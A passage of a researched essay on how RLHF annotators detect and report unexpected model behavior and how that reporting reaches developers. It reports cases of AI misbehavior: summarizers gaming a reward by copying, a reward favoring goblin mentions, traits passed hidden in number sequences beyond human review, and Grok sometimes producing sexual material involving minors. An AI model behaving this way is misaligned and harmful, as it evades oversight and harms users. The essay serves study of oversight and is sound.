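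The researchers offered two explanations. The simpler one is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. They checked 30 summaries from each source, and 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. A model that had learned from human-written summaries paraphrased more, and only 8 of its Reddit summaries and 19 of its news summaries were accurate. Its errors often came from swapping names or combining sentences wrongly. The instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying, so labels that followed them would have encouraged copying.

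But this did not explain why annotators preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers concluded that the annotators were judging quality differently from how the team intended. An annotator who took copying as a sign of accuracy could also work faster.

The model copied almost all the time, so anyone who checked for copying could hardly have missed it. The annotators had no reason to report it because they didn't know that the researchers wanted something other than copied sentences. The researchers blamed their failure to detect the copying partly on the difficulty of quality control in online data collection. Scale AI, the vendor, tested its freelancers with questions whose answers trusted annotators had agreed on, but those questions used outputs from the original model, which copied less.

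A summary copied from its source can still be a good summary. The problem becomes clear when someone compares many summaries with their sources and counts the copied sentences. The researchers did this with a simple text comparison, which required no human judgment once someone had thought to run it. A model applying a written rubric can also miss the behavior if the rubric does not mention it.

### Getting used to a behavior

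Annotators who stay on a project a long time are in the best position to notice that a model has changed, but they can also get used to the change. Ziegler and colleagues saw signs of this when they had annotators rate outputs from 1 to 10 in an early version of their system. The scores tended to drift during training as annotators adjusted to the changing model's outputs. An answer that would have stood out in the first week might seem normal a month later, once most answers looked like it.

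The team switched to asking which output was best, partly because of this drift. Comparisons avoid a shifting scale, but they also remove a possible sign that something has changed. If every answer gets worse by the same amount, annotators can choose the better ones as before.

Repeated exposure could also make people more sensitive. One of the two readers in Zamaraeva and colleagues' project felt that reading so many examples had sharpened their reaction to "rather than". The labels are inconclusive, because that reader marked 11.5 percent of the 2026 uses in the main set as annoying and 17.9 percent in a set labeled later, while the other reader's rate dropped from 8.3 to 5.0 percent. Both readers were looking for one particular phrase, so their experience is weak evidence about annotators who get used to something nobody has pointed out.

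### Annotators who use a model themselves

An annotator can paste two answers into a chatbot and ask which is better. The label then looks like any other human label, even though the person may have read very little. If this happens often, the developer will overestimate how many outputs people have read.

McAleese and colleagues studied an open version of this arrangement. They gave some contractors a review written by a model, CriticGPT, and let them edit it. The contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments, but less often reworded them or added their own. These contractors wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

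This suggests that a model can help annotators find known kinds of error, but its list of suggested problems may draw their attention away from unexpected behavior that isn't on the list. If the assisting model is closely related to the model under review, it may also share the odd habit and fail to flag it. The OpenAI experiment measured bugs and the quality of reviews, so it doesn't rule this out.

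### Traits that no reader could see

Some data can pass on a behavior even though it contains nothing for a reader to notice. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the researchers gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that broke the required number format, then trained a second model on the rest. The second model also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared when both models had started from the same base model, but generally not otherwise.

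A person could have read every one of those sequences without learning anything about owls. The researchers found that a tendency to give harmful answers could spread in the same way.

The experiment concerned text that one model writes to train another, not the pairs of answers that annotators compare. But developers do train on text written by models, and q is zero for a trait hidden in this way, so having more people read the training data would not help. An annotator might still notice the trait later in the second model's answers, if someone happened to ask it about animals.

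## What a preference label can carry, and what needs a comment or a power to stop

An annotator who notices something odd still has to record it, but a preference label records only which answer was better. If both answers have the same fault, the label doesn't show it.

### A fault that both answers share

This follows from the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts choices using only the difference between the two answers' scores, r(A) − r(B). Suppose answer A deserves a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, so an annotator prefers A 73 percent of the time. The language model then starts ending every answer with an insult, which lowers each score by three points. The scores are now −1 and −2, but the difference is still 1, so the annotator still prefers A 73 percent of the time.

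Showing people more answers at once doesn't determine the overall level of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four answers, and modeled the chance of each choice as e^r for that answer divided by the sum of e^r for all four, where r is an answer's score. Subtracting three points from every score multiplies the top and bottom of that fraction by e^−3, which cancels and leaves the chances unchanged. The team therefore had to set the level by convention, and made the scores of the starting model's outputs average zero.

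The insult does affect the label when only one answer has it. If A ends with an insult and B doesn't, the scores are −1 and 1, and the chance that the annotator prefers A drops from 73 to 12 percent. How often this happens depends on how common the insult is. If it appears independently in a fraction f of answers, exactly one answer in a pair has it with probability 2f(1 − f), and both have it with probability f²:

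| Answers with the insult | Pairs where one answer has it | Pairs where both have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 18% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 81% |
| 99% | 2% | 98% |

A preference label can help expose a fault only when one answer in the pair has it and the other doesn't, so a fault in 99 percent of answers produces no more useful pairs than a fault in 1 percent. Both answers also respond to the same prompt, so a fault that depends on the prompt tends to appear in both or neither, leaving even fewer useful pairs.

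Two percent of 50,000 comparisons is still about 1,000 pairs, which may be enough for a reward model to learn to penalize the insult. The next round of training could then make insults rarer without anyone at the company finding out about them. If every answer contains the insult, comparisons between them provide no information about it.

A developer can avoid this by comparing the new model with an old one. Ziegler and colleagues collected some comparisons with two outputs from the starting model and two from the current policy, to estimate how often the current policy won. A fault that only the current policy has wouldn't cancel out in these comparisons. It would lower the policy's win rate, and the team could tell that something had gone wrong but not what.

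### The reversed reward

One of that project's training runs, on the story task, went wrong in a way that accurate labels made worse. Annotators were supposed to mark down sexually explicit text.

While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Normally the policy would have maximized the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty, called the KL penalty after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, keeps the text readable. When the team trained a small model without it, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

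Reversing the sign of this combined reward would turn the penalty into a bonus for moving away from natural language, and the output would usually be gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Judging by the result that the researchers describe, the two reversals of the penalty canceled and the policy maximized this instead:

−r(answer) − β · log(probability under the new policy / probability under the starting model)

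Training now pushed the policy toward the lowest-scoring text that was still fluent English. Ziegler and colleagues show that the best possible policy under the normal reward multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Reversing the reward changes the multiplier to e^(−r/β). If β is 1, a cheerful continuation scores 2 and an explicit one scores −2, normal training would multiply the odds of the cheerful one over the explicit one by about 55, while the reversed reward would divide them by the same amount.

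Because the instructions called for very low ratings of explicit text, the policy quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when continuing an innocent excerpt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The annotators were not at fault. The more consistently they marked explicit text down, the better the reward model could recognize it, and the more strongly the reversed reward pushed the policy toward it. To fix the problem, someone had to tell the researchers that the model was writing pornography, because a preference label could not convey that.

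In the normal version of the task, Scale AI's system accepted an excerpt with four continuations and returned a number from 0 to 3 for the one the annotator chose. It had no number for "none of these". The instructions said not to choose an explicit continuation, but an annotator who saw four explicit ones had to break that rule to submit an answer.

The accident may have happened under the earlier version, which used ratings from 1 to 10, since the researchers mention "very low ratings". If so, the average rating would probably have fallen sharply, but a person or program would have had to be watching it to notice.

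### A cord that annotators could pull

Ziegler and colleagues suggested that something like Toyota's Andon cord could have prevented the accident "by allowing any labeler to stop a problematic training process". This would give annotators stop authority, the power to halt a process without first getting approval.

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who sees a defect pulls the *andon* cord, named after a Japanese word for a lamp. This lights up a signal board and calls a team leader to the workstation. If they fix the problem before the car is due to leave that station, the line keeps moving. Otherwise it stops. The first pull is therefore a request for help, and most problems don't have to stop the factory.

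Annotators could have used a stop cord in 2019 only if they saw the outputs in time. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), a shorter account of the same project, labels in online collection typically came back about 30 minutes after the model had written the text. So annotators on an overnight run could have seen the explicit continuations while the researchers slept. Neither account mentions whether any annotators tried to complain.

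In online collection, the annotators had a crude way to stop the model. If they had all stopped working, the run would have paused to wait for their labels. But one worried annotator could not have done this alone, because the others would have kept labeling.

Batched collection, which the same researchers recommended, would weaken annotators' power to intervene, because they couldn't stop a round that was already going wrong. They could still stop the developer from releasing the broken model or starting the next round with it, but only after the developer had paid for the bad round.

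False alarms are the main drawback of letting annotators stop a run. A paused run can usually continue from a saved copy of the model, so a mistaken stop wastes time and leaves computers idle but need not destroy any work. If annotators stopped a run by mistake once in every 10,000 labels, a run with 60,000 labels would have six false alarms. If each one paused the run for eight hours until a researcher woke up, the run would lose two days.

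Requiring several pulls would prevent nearly all false alarms. Suppose training stops only when annotators pull the cord on at least three labels in a batch of 100. If mistaken pulls are independent, false alarms would stop about one run in 10,000. If every continuation is explicit and annotators pull the cord on just one label in ten, the first such batch has a 99.8 percent chance of stopping training.

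These figures are invented, and real mistakes would not be independent, because an unclear instruction could lead many annotators to pull the cord for the same bad reason. But the 2019 accident produced a great many obvious failures, which are the easiest kind for a rule like this to distinguish from occasional mistakes. The rule would almost never respond to a model that insults one user in 10,000. A single report of such an insult is still worth reading, but it doesn't justify stopping the run before anyone has read it.

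A developer could also set up an automatic stop that uses ordinary labels. If the current policy suddenly lost nearly every comparison with the starting model, the software could pause training and alert a researcher. This would probably have caught the reversed reward, if annotators were comparing the two models during that run. It would not have caught the copied sentences in the team's summaries, because annotators liked those.

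### Scores, boxes, flags and comments

Most problems don't call for stopping anything, and the annotation page can give people other ways to record them. Suppose both answers to a request for a cover letter end with the same insult to the applicant. What the developer receives depends on what the page allows:

| What the annotator does | What the developer receives |
|---|---|
| Chooses the better answer | A label that does not reflect the insult |
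| Scores each answer separately | Two low scores, with no reason |
| Ticks fixed boxes | A tick, if one of the boxes fits |
| Presses a flag button | A sign that something is wrong with this item |
| Writes a comment | A description of the insult |
| Skips the item | No label, and perhaps no record of the reason |

Scoring each response separately can, in principle, reveal a fault that both share, because both scores can fall. But Ziegler and colleagues found separate scores hard to use. Two good annotators could use the scale differently, so the team had to adjust their scores before comparing them. If most scores were 7 or 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drift, which is a serious weakness in a warning system because a gradual decline in quality might leave the average unchanged.

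Fixed yes/no questions are narrower, so their answers are easier to compare over time. The 11 yes/no questions in OpenAI's InstructGPT project also covered invented facts, failure to follow the instruction, opinions, moral judgments and whether the output was inappropriate for a customer assistant. If annotators had been ticking a box for sexual content in 2019, the share of outputs ticked would have risen to nearly 100 percent.

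Questions like these let a developer measure how common a fault is in each model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that GPT-3 invented information in 41 percent of its outputs on tasks that required it to use only the text provided, compared with 21 percent for InstructGPT. A preference label could show that people liked InstructGPT's answers more, but not that about a fifth of those answers still contained invented information.

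But someone has to think of a problem before they can add a checkbox for it. None of the 11 questions would have picked out an overused phrase or a summary copied from its source. A broader question can cover more, but it is harder to answer consistently. OpenAI asked whether an output was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because annotators had to speculate too much about how people would use the text. The questions changed during the project, so some rates did not cover all of the data.

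The project also reported that annotators marked 7.9 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model as ambiguous and 6.9 percent as containing sensitive content. This shows that people will use such fields regularly when the task asks them to, but the figures don't measure how often they would report something odd in the model's answer. Data on voluntary flags and comments are scarce.

Skipping is the weakest of these options. In OpenAI's project, a skip caused by a bizarre answer would have looked like one caused by an unclear prompt. A rise in skips might still be a clue if the developer counted them for each model version, particularly if the prompts stayed the same.

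A comment can describe a fault that nobody anticipated. Ziegler and colleagues also thought that asking for descriptions could reduce disagreement. When the researchers chose the best of four summaries, they agreed only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choices. One reason was that each summary could have a different flaw, and people disagreed about which flaw mattered most. If the developer asks for a problem instead of a choice, one person can mention an invented date and another a missing name, and each can agree that the other has found a real problem.

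Developers can also train on descriptions. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lists six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and preferences between descriptions. A description assigns a value to a feature of a situation or action rather than to a whole output. A low value for insults would apply to both cover letters, so it would not cancel out. However, the project used simulated feedback, and an annotator's comment may be far less tidy than a feature with a number attached.

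In a later summarization project, OpenAI's annotation website had space for workers to explain their choices or raise concerns about a question. OpenAI also asked them to write down what they thought a summary meant before they saw the original post, which brought out ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. These written interpretations were useful and didn't require workers to decide that something was worth reporting.

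Pressing a flag button takes less effort than writing a comment, and a developer can count flags by model version. But someone still has to open the flagged items to find out what is wrong. A page with both a button and a comment box would let annotators flag a problem quickly and explain it if they have time.

### Looking for unexpected traits in thousands of labels

Large sets of labels can reveal patterns that no annotator reported and perhaps none noticed. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to search for these patterns without deciding in advance what to look for. They applied it to seven public datasets, including choices by Anthropic's crowdworkers and votes by users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots.

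Their method has three steps:

1. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model checks the description against 300 other pairs.
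3. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

Some of the results would probably have surprised the people who collected the data. Among LMArena users, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the competing answer often contained unsafe material. In Community Alignment, a dataset of annotators' choices in conversations about values, emphasizing sustainability lowered the chance of winning by 34 points. Three-quarters of those annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning, and the examples suggested that they disliked the emphasis because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn from their choices to penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

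The researchers then used the pattern in the LMArena votes to correct the data. They reversed up to 1,000 labels where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (random guessing would give 25 percent), with no noticeable loss in its other abilities.

The method starts by subtracting one answer from the other, so it cannot find a trait that both answers always share. Movva and colleagues give the example that if the two answers in every pair are both secular or both traditional, the data can't show which values people prefer. The traits it can find therefore depend on how the developer generates the answers. In one dataset, the answers came from 21 different models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Another dataset used a single model, prompted to give answers with diverse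 values, and those answers differed more in topic.

A list of 32 features is also likely to miss rare traits. The examples the researchers highlight appear in 4 to 45 percent of pairs. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, so this analysis would not have found a new way of cheating on code.

Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset explained their choices, which allowed a partial check on the features. A language model judged that 60.4 percent of 5,000 explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair of responses, compared with 33.3 percent for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. Many of the remaining explanations were probably too brief or vague to match anything, but some may have contained information that the features missed. Because the annotators were explaining why one response was better,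 their explanations are a poor guide to what they would write if asked whether anything seemed strange.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses language models to condense a set of preferences into written principles, which a developer can inspect for biases. When Movva and colleagues compared their own method with this one, theirs found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences. It also found the LMArena users' votes against refusals, which the older method had missed.

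The search is simpler once someone has noticed a particular trait. When OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often, the company compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained those words with outputs from the same tasks that did not. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, a reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality consistently favored the outputs that mentioned the creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

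This comparison used reward scores, not annotators' labels, and it worked because many outputs didn't mention goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a feedback loop in training had spread the habit from the Nerdy personality to other modes. If every output had mentioned goblins, the company could have compared them only with outputs from an older model.

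## How an annotator's report reaches the developer, or fails to

An annotator's comment about a strange output is useful only if it reaches someone who can change the model. In the small projects of 2022, annotators could message the researchers on Slack. But *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes a later statement by Anthropic that outside data work platforms are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers" on its projects.

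When annotators work through a vendor, a report may have to pass from the annotator to a team lead, a manager at the vendor, the developer's data team, and then the researchers who train the model. Field studies of the vendor's part of this route mostly concern companies that label images or check products, and preference annotation may work differently.

### Inside the vendor

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia. The Sofia company had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, whom it usually paid by the picture. In one project, five of the freelancers marked damage on photographs of cars for a Spanish client. They sent questions over Slack to a colleague, Ali, who reviewed their work and had translated the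 instructions into Arabic for those with little English. Only Eva, the founder, dealt with the client, so an annotator's question had to pass through two people, and perhaps a translation, to reach the client.

Ali did not know what the pictures were for, and Eva vaguely thought they might help insurance customers report damage. When an interviewer asked Ali why the client wanted the pictures marked this way, he said he didn't ask about such things. He felt that clients' instructions normally contained everything the team needed.

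People who don't know the purpose of their work can't easily tell a fault from something the client wants. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) adds that workers often see the client as better informed, because the client supplied the data and chose the labels. An annotator who thinks this way might assume a bizarre answer is a deliberate test.

*Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes a larger operation. One of the researchers spent 160 hours at two annotation centers in India in 2022. Annotators worked in teams of about eight to ten under a team lead. The leads reported to an assistant manager, and managers dealt with the clients. The largest projects had up to 1,500 annotators, and some produced more than 50,000 annotations a day.

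Team leads passed on clients' new instructions and priorities in meetings, and managers sent clients progress reports and asked them for clarification. But much of the information sent upward was numbers, such as attendance and completed tasks. The researchers warn that organizations that depend on counting can come to treat anything they can't count as unimportant. Describing a strange output doesn't add to an annotator's total for the day, and the time it takes may reduce that total.

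In a project with dozens of teams, each team lead might hear about an odd phrase once and dismiss it as a fluke. A manager who receives reports from every team could recognize the pattern, but could also block all of those reports by deciding once that a whole type of problem isn't worth passing on. More readers can make up for inattentive ones, but not for a manager who makes that decision.

Suppose the vendor's manager passes on 80 percent of the types of problem that annotators report, and the developer's data team passes on 80 percent of those it receives. Each type then has at most a 64 percent chance of reaching the researchers, however many annotators report it. In practice, a thousand complaints would be harder to dismiss than one, but a second route to the developer could still help more than a larger workforce.

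*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review published in August 2026, reports that several industry teams have experimented with better communication channels between engineers and annotation teams, along with changes to pay and mental health support.

### What a report costs the annotator

Reporting takes time, which matters most to annotators paid by the task. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 annotations a week as an example of one person's output. Over a 40-hour week, that is one every 2.4 minutes, so an annotator who spends five minutes on a report loses the pay for about two annotations. If nobody replies, the annotator has little reason to report anything again.

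Annotators may also worry that the client will refuse to pay them. On some crowdwork platforms, clients can reject a worker's answers and withhold payment but keep the data. According to *Whose Ground Truth?*, unclear instructions and a lack of meaningful feedback channels often cause these rejections. A worker who can't ask how to handle a strange output has a reason to choose whatever answer seems least likely to be rejected.

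Vendors organize their procedures around delivering what the client ordered. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) drew on interviews with managers, clients and annotators, most of whom labeled data for self-driving cars. It concluded that vendors' procedures serve annotation companies and their clients more than the workers. An unexpected warning could be valuable to the client, but a vendor paid for labels has little reason to spend staff time on it unless the contract covers it.

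Confidentiality can block other routes for a report. Miceli and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements before their fieldwork, and the client in the car project did not let them publish its labels, which it considered a strategic advantage. Similar agreements for annotators would not necessarily prevent them from reporting to the vendor, but could stop them from asking someone at another vendor whether they had seen the same thing, or from going to a journalist when the vendor does nothing.

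### Test questions with known answers

Vendors need to check whether annotators are reading the answers. One common method is to mix in golden questions, which are test questions whose answers the company already knows. An annotator who gets too many wrong may lose a bonus or be removed from the project.

The alternative is to have an expert check ordinary labels, which is expensive because people can reasonably disagree about which answer is better. In the model that Liu, Wang and colleagues use, an annotator judges a share η of the items carefully and guesses on the rest. The chance that the annotator and an expert choose the same answer is:

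P(agreement) = (1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how clear the choices are and how far the expert shares the annotators' preferences. Suppose each comparison is fairly close, so that a careful annotator and the expert each have a 70 percent chance of choosing the better answer. Then c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16. A careful annotator would agree with the expert 58 percent of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items would agree 56.4 percent.

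That difference is so small that, on three of the four datasets the researchers examined, an expert would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to detect it, even under optimistic assumptions. The researchers point out that a company able to pay for this could hire the experts to annotate instead. The cost also affects early warning, because it makes a second person unlikely to read most of what an annotator reads.

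Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good test question needs a clear answer and should look like an ordinary task. To test this, they had 90 people on Prolific judge which response was safer in each of nine pairs, two of which were test questions. Half of the participants saw test questions that looked like the other pairs, while the rest saw the same two questions with an added instruction to choose a particular response. Everyone who answered both test questions correctly received a bonus worth half of the base pay.

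| Type of test question | Accuracy on other questions after passing | Accuracy on other questions after failing |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary task | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions were better at separating careful annotators from careless ones, although the groups were small.

Disguising the tests also means an annotator has to consider the expected answer on every question. In this experiment, someone who would otherwise have passed but gave an unexpected answer to one randomly chosen question had a two-in-nine chance of losing the bonus, an average loss of about 11 percent of base pay. An annotator who prefers the plainer response because the other contains something odd might decide it is safer to choose the one most people would.

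This pressure affects the label more directly than the report, because an annotator can choose the expected answer and still write a comment about a strange sentence in it. But the comment earns no bonus. The experiment did not measure comments, so it can't show whether golden questions make annotators less willing to report what they notice.

The way a company chooses its test questions could cause annotators to fail for rejecting a bad answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to select the pairs of answers where it was most certain which was better. This generally worked well, and on most of six public datasets, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90 percent of the time for the most certain tenth of the pairs. But a reward model can also be very certain about an answer that exploits one of its flaws. If a company selected test questions this way from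 its latest model's outputs, such an answer could be marked "correct", and an annotator who recognized the problem and rejected the answer would fail the test. The researchers suggest having human experts filter the selected questions, which would reduce this risk if the experts noticed the flaw.

### Checking annotators against themselves

Another method has no expected answer. The company gives an annotator some of the same pairs twice and checks whether the two labels match. Liu, Wang and colleagues model the chance of a match as:

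P(match) = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

δ accounts for careful annotators who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator matches their own earlier label 95 percent of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items matches 86 percent of the time. The gap is nine percentage points, compared with 1.6 in the expert example, so the company can detect carelessness with far fewer checks.

Annotators with unusual opinions can pass this test as long as they are consistent, so it is less likely to screen out people who notice things others miss. But someone who overlooks an insult the first time and changes the label after noticing it the second time will seem less reliable. The model is also based on the assumption that careless annotators guess at random, whereas someone who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent without reading either one.

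The form of the bonus matters too. With an all-or-nothing bonus, annotators can do only enough to pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared what a company gains under different bonus schemes with what it would gain if it could observe annotators' care directly. With n checked labels, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under an all-or-nothing bonus and 1/n under a bonus that rises steadily with the score. If these rates held exactly for small numbers, going from 25 checks to 100 would reduce the shortfall to about 42 percent of its original size with the all-or-nothing bonus and 25 percent with the steadily rising one.

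A gradual bonus also makes it less risky to give an unexpected answer. With 100 test questions, one wrong answer would cost 1 percent of a bonus proportional to the score, but could cost all of a bonus that required a perfect result. Neither scheme pays for reporting something outside the task. The researchers' model counts effort as a loss to the annotator, so in that model writing such a report would only leave the annotator worse off.

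### Google's contract raters

People who rated answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, have described many of these pressures. Thousands of them worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, at $16 to $21 an hour. Several spoke to the Guardian in 2025, and Tangermann summarized their accounts in *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, published in the online magazine Futurism.

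Rachel Sawyer, a "generalist rater", told the Guardian she was shocked to be working with distressing content. She had received no warning and signed no consent form, and neither her job title nor description mentioned content moderation. Another rater said she felt pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Others described tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines. One said the raters had no idea how their work would be used.

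Changing guidelines and deadlines could discourage annotators from reporting odd behavior they happen to notice. When the guidelines keep changing, annotators have more trouble telling whether an odd answer reflects a change in the model or a new rule. Deadlines leave them less time to stop and ask.

Google told the Guardian that raters provide external feedback that helps it "measure how well our systems are working", but that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". This description makes the raters sound more like evaluators than the preference annotators whose labels train a reward model. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic, which declined to comment for the article, assigned workers to support Google engineers on projects including Gemini.

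Google had also reportedly instructed GlobalLogic in December 2024 to stop raters from skipping prompts that required expertise they lacked. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* attributes this to internal guidance seen by TechCrunch. Earlier guidelines told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics.

This change could have led people to read more outputs. But a rating from someone without medical training might give false reassurance about a wrong dose. The change does less harm to warnings about insults and other obviously odd behavior.

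Similar complaints go back further. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarized Bloomberg's interviews with workers at two other contractors, Appen and Accenture, who reviewed answers by Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Some reportedly earned as little as $14 an hour and worked very fast. In 2024, half a dozen former GlobalLogic workers told The Christian Science Monitor that they had found the experience disheartening and had not felt like respected professionals.

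According to AFP, almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic in September 2025, after several had complained about differences in pay. The remaining raters could reasonably have concluded that speaking up was risky, although the complaints were not about Gemini's behavior and the timing does not prove that they caused the dismissals.

Whistleblower protection for annotators under California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, and under EU law depends on which workers and which disclosures each law covers. A law that covers only a developer's own employees would not protect a freelancer paid by a vendor. Even a law that covers freelancers would rarely help if it protected only reports of legal violations or serious danger, because an odd phrase or a single insult would seldom qualify. Most incidental reports are about similarly minor behavior, so annotators depend mainly on how the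 vendor and the developer choose to treat them.

### Whether the developer has reason to listen

A report that reaches the developer still has to persuade someone. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can have: extending the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, providing independent evidence, and holding some authority over how the model should behave. Coyne writes about labels, but the distinction also helps explain how much weight an unsolicited report deserves.

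OpenAI's InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when hiring, they tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Under extension, designers can overrule any label they disagree with, since the aim is to reproduce the designers' own judgment.

An annotator's complaint that the model writes pornography when continuing an innocent story contains an observation as well as an opinion. The designers can overrule the opinion that the model shouldn't do this, but they still have reason to want the observation, because they can't judge the behavior themselves until they know about it.

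An annotator who lacks the expertise to judge a medical answer has still seen what the model wrote, and a developer can check the report by opening the item. In a hypothetical case where each report takes five minutes to check and one in 100 reveals a serious fault, finding each serious fault would take a little over eight hours of staff time.

How much a single annotator's report can show depends on its subject. One person's view that a joke is offensive is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, and Coyne argues that a developer normally needs a representative group to find that out. No such group is needed for a report that a program deletes the wrong file, because an engineer can run the program to check. Google's description of its raters fits this account well. If their job is to help measure how well a system works, a fault that the rating form doesn't cover is still useful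 evidence about the system.

Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has authority over a developer. An unsolicited report from one person therefore can't oblige the developer to change the model. A group might acquire authority if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions. Organizations can also delegate authority to a role, as governments do when they create independent agencies. A developer that gave an annotator the power to stop a training run would be delegating authority in this way.

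The three models can conflict in practice. Coyne sees testing annotators against the designers' answers as a clear sign of the extension model. A developer that removes everyone who fails such tests may be left with annotators who share its blind spots, which is a problem if it also wants them to notice what it has missed.

The Slack channel in Anthropic's 2022 project involved a similar tension. Coyne says the project relied on annotators' independent judgment, and argues that discussing hard cases with the researchers diluted that independence, though it may have been necessary in practice. But the channel also let annotators reach the researchers without going through a manager. A developer could try to preserve both independence and direct contact by accepting reports of strange behavior in the channel but refusing to advise on which answer to choose. Annotators would then have to tell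 a fault from a difficult comparison, and they would often need to ask the researchers which it was.

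## What human readers have caught in practice

The complaint about slow models at Anthropic made it through all four links, but it was about waiting time, not anything a model had written. The better-known cases concern what models wrote or drew, and most became public because workers spoke to reporters. Annotators noticed some of these problems, and other staff or users noticed the rest.

### Sexual material in the work of Grok's annotators

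xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. Its annotators, whom it called "AI tutors", numbered in the hundreds. In September 2025, Business Insider (2025) reported that some xAI workers had encountered sexual material on the job, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 30 current and former employees, 12 of whom described large volumes of explicit content, according to a summary in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025).

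Some of this material came from users and some from Grok. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit* (2025), a follow-up the next day, reports that users had asked Grok for pornographic images of children and for stories that placed minors in sexual situations. Staff said Grok had sometimes produced such material in response.

When Grok refused a request, the model worked as it should, and the annotator learned something about a user. Only the cases where Grok complied were evidence of a fault in the model. One former worker quoted in Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* was shocked by how many people were "looking for that kind of thing", a remark about what users wanted. The number of workers who encountered the material is therefore a poor guide to how often Grok generated it.

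The workers' reports were only partly incidental. Many workers had signed agreements acknowledging that they might see disturbing content, even on general annotation projects, where explicit requests could turn up unpredictably. xAI had told them to flag illegal content in an internal system, and later also required them to report it directly to managers. They were xAI employees, so their reports didn't have to pass through a vendor.

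xAI used the flags to quarantine the material and keep it out of future training data. This was a sensible precaution, but it dealt with the individual item. Deleting a bad output keeps the model from learning from it, but doesn't explain why the model produced it or prevent the next one. For that, someone would have had to separate the flags on Grok's own outputs from the flags on users' requests and take the pattern to the people training the model. The published summaries describe the quarantine but no step of this kind, and they don't give the time between a flag and any change to Grok.

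The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child abuse material in the United States, said xAI filed no reports for 2024. By September 2026, xAI was claiming in a lawsuit that it had filed more than 73,000 reports that year, leading to at least 244 arrests, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026).

These two figures support only limited conclusions. The workers spoke to Business Insider in 2025, so we can't tell from the 2024 figure what happened to flags they raised in 2025. Reporting was also growing very fast across the industry. Tangermann gives NCMEC's total for reports involving generative AI as 67,000 in 2024 and over 440,000 in the first half of 2025. Companies can also find such material with software, so there is no reason to credit all 73,000 reports to annotators.

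### Warnings about Grok's image tools

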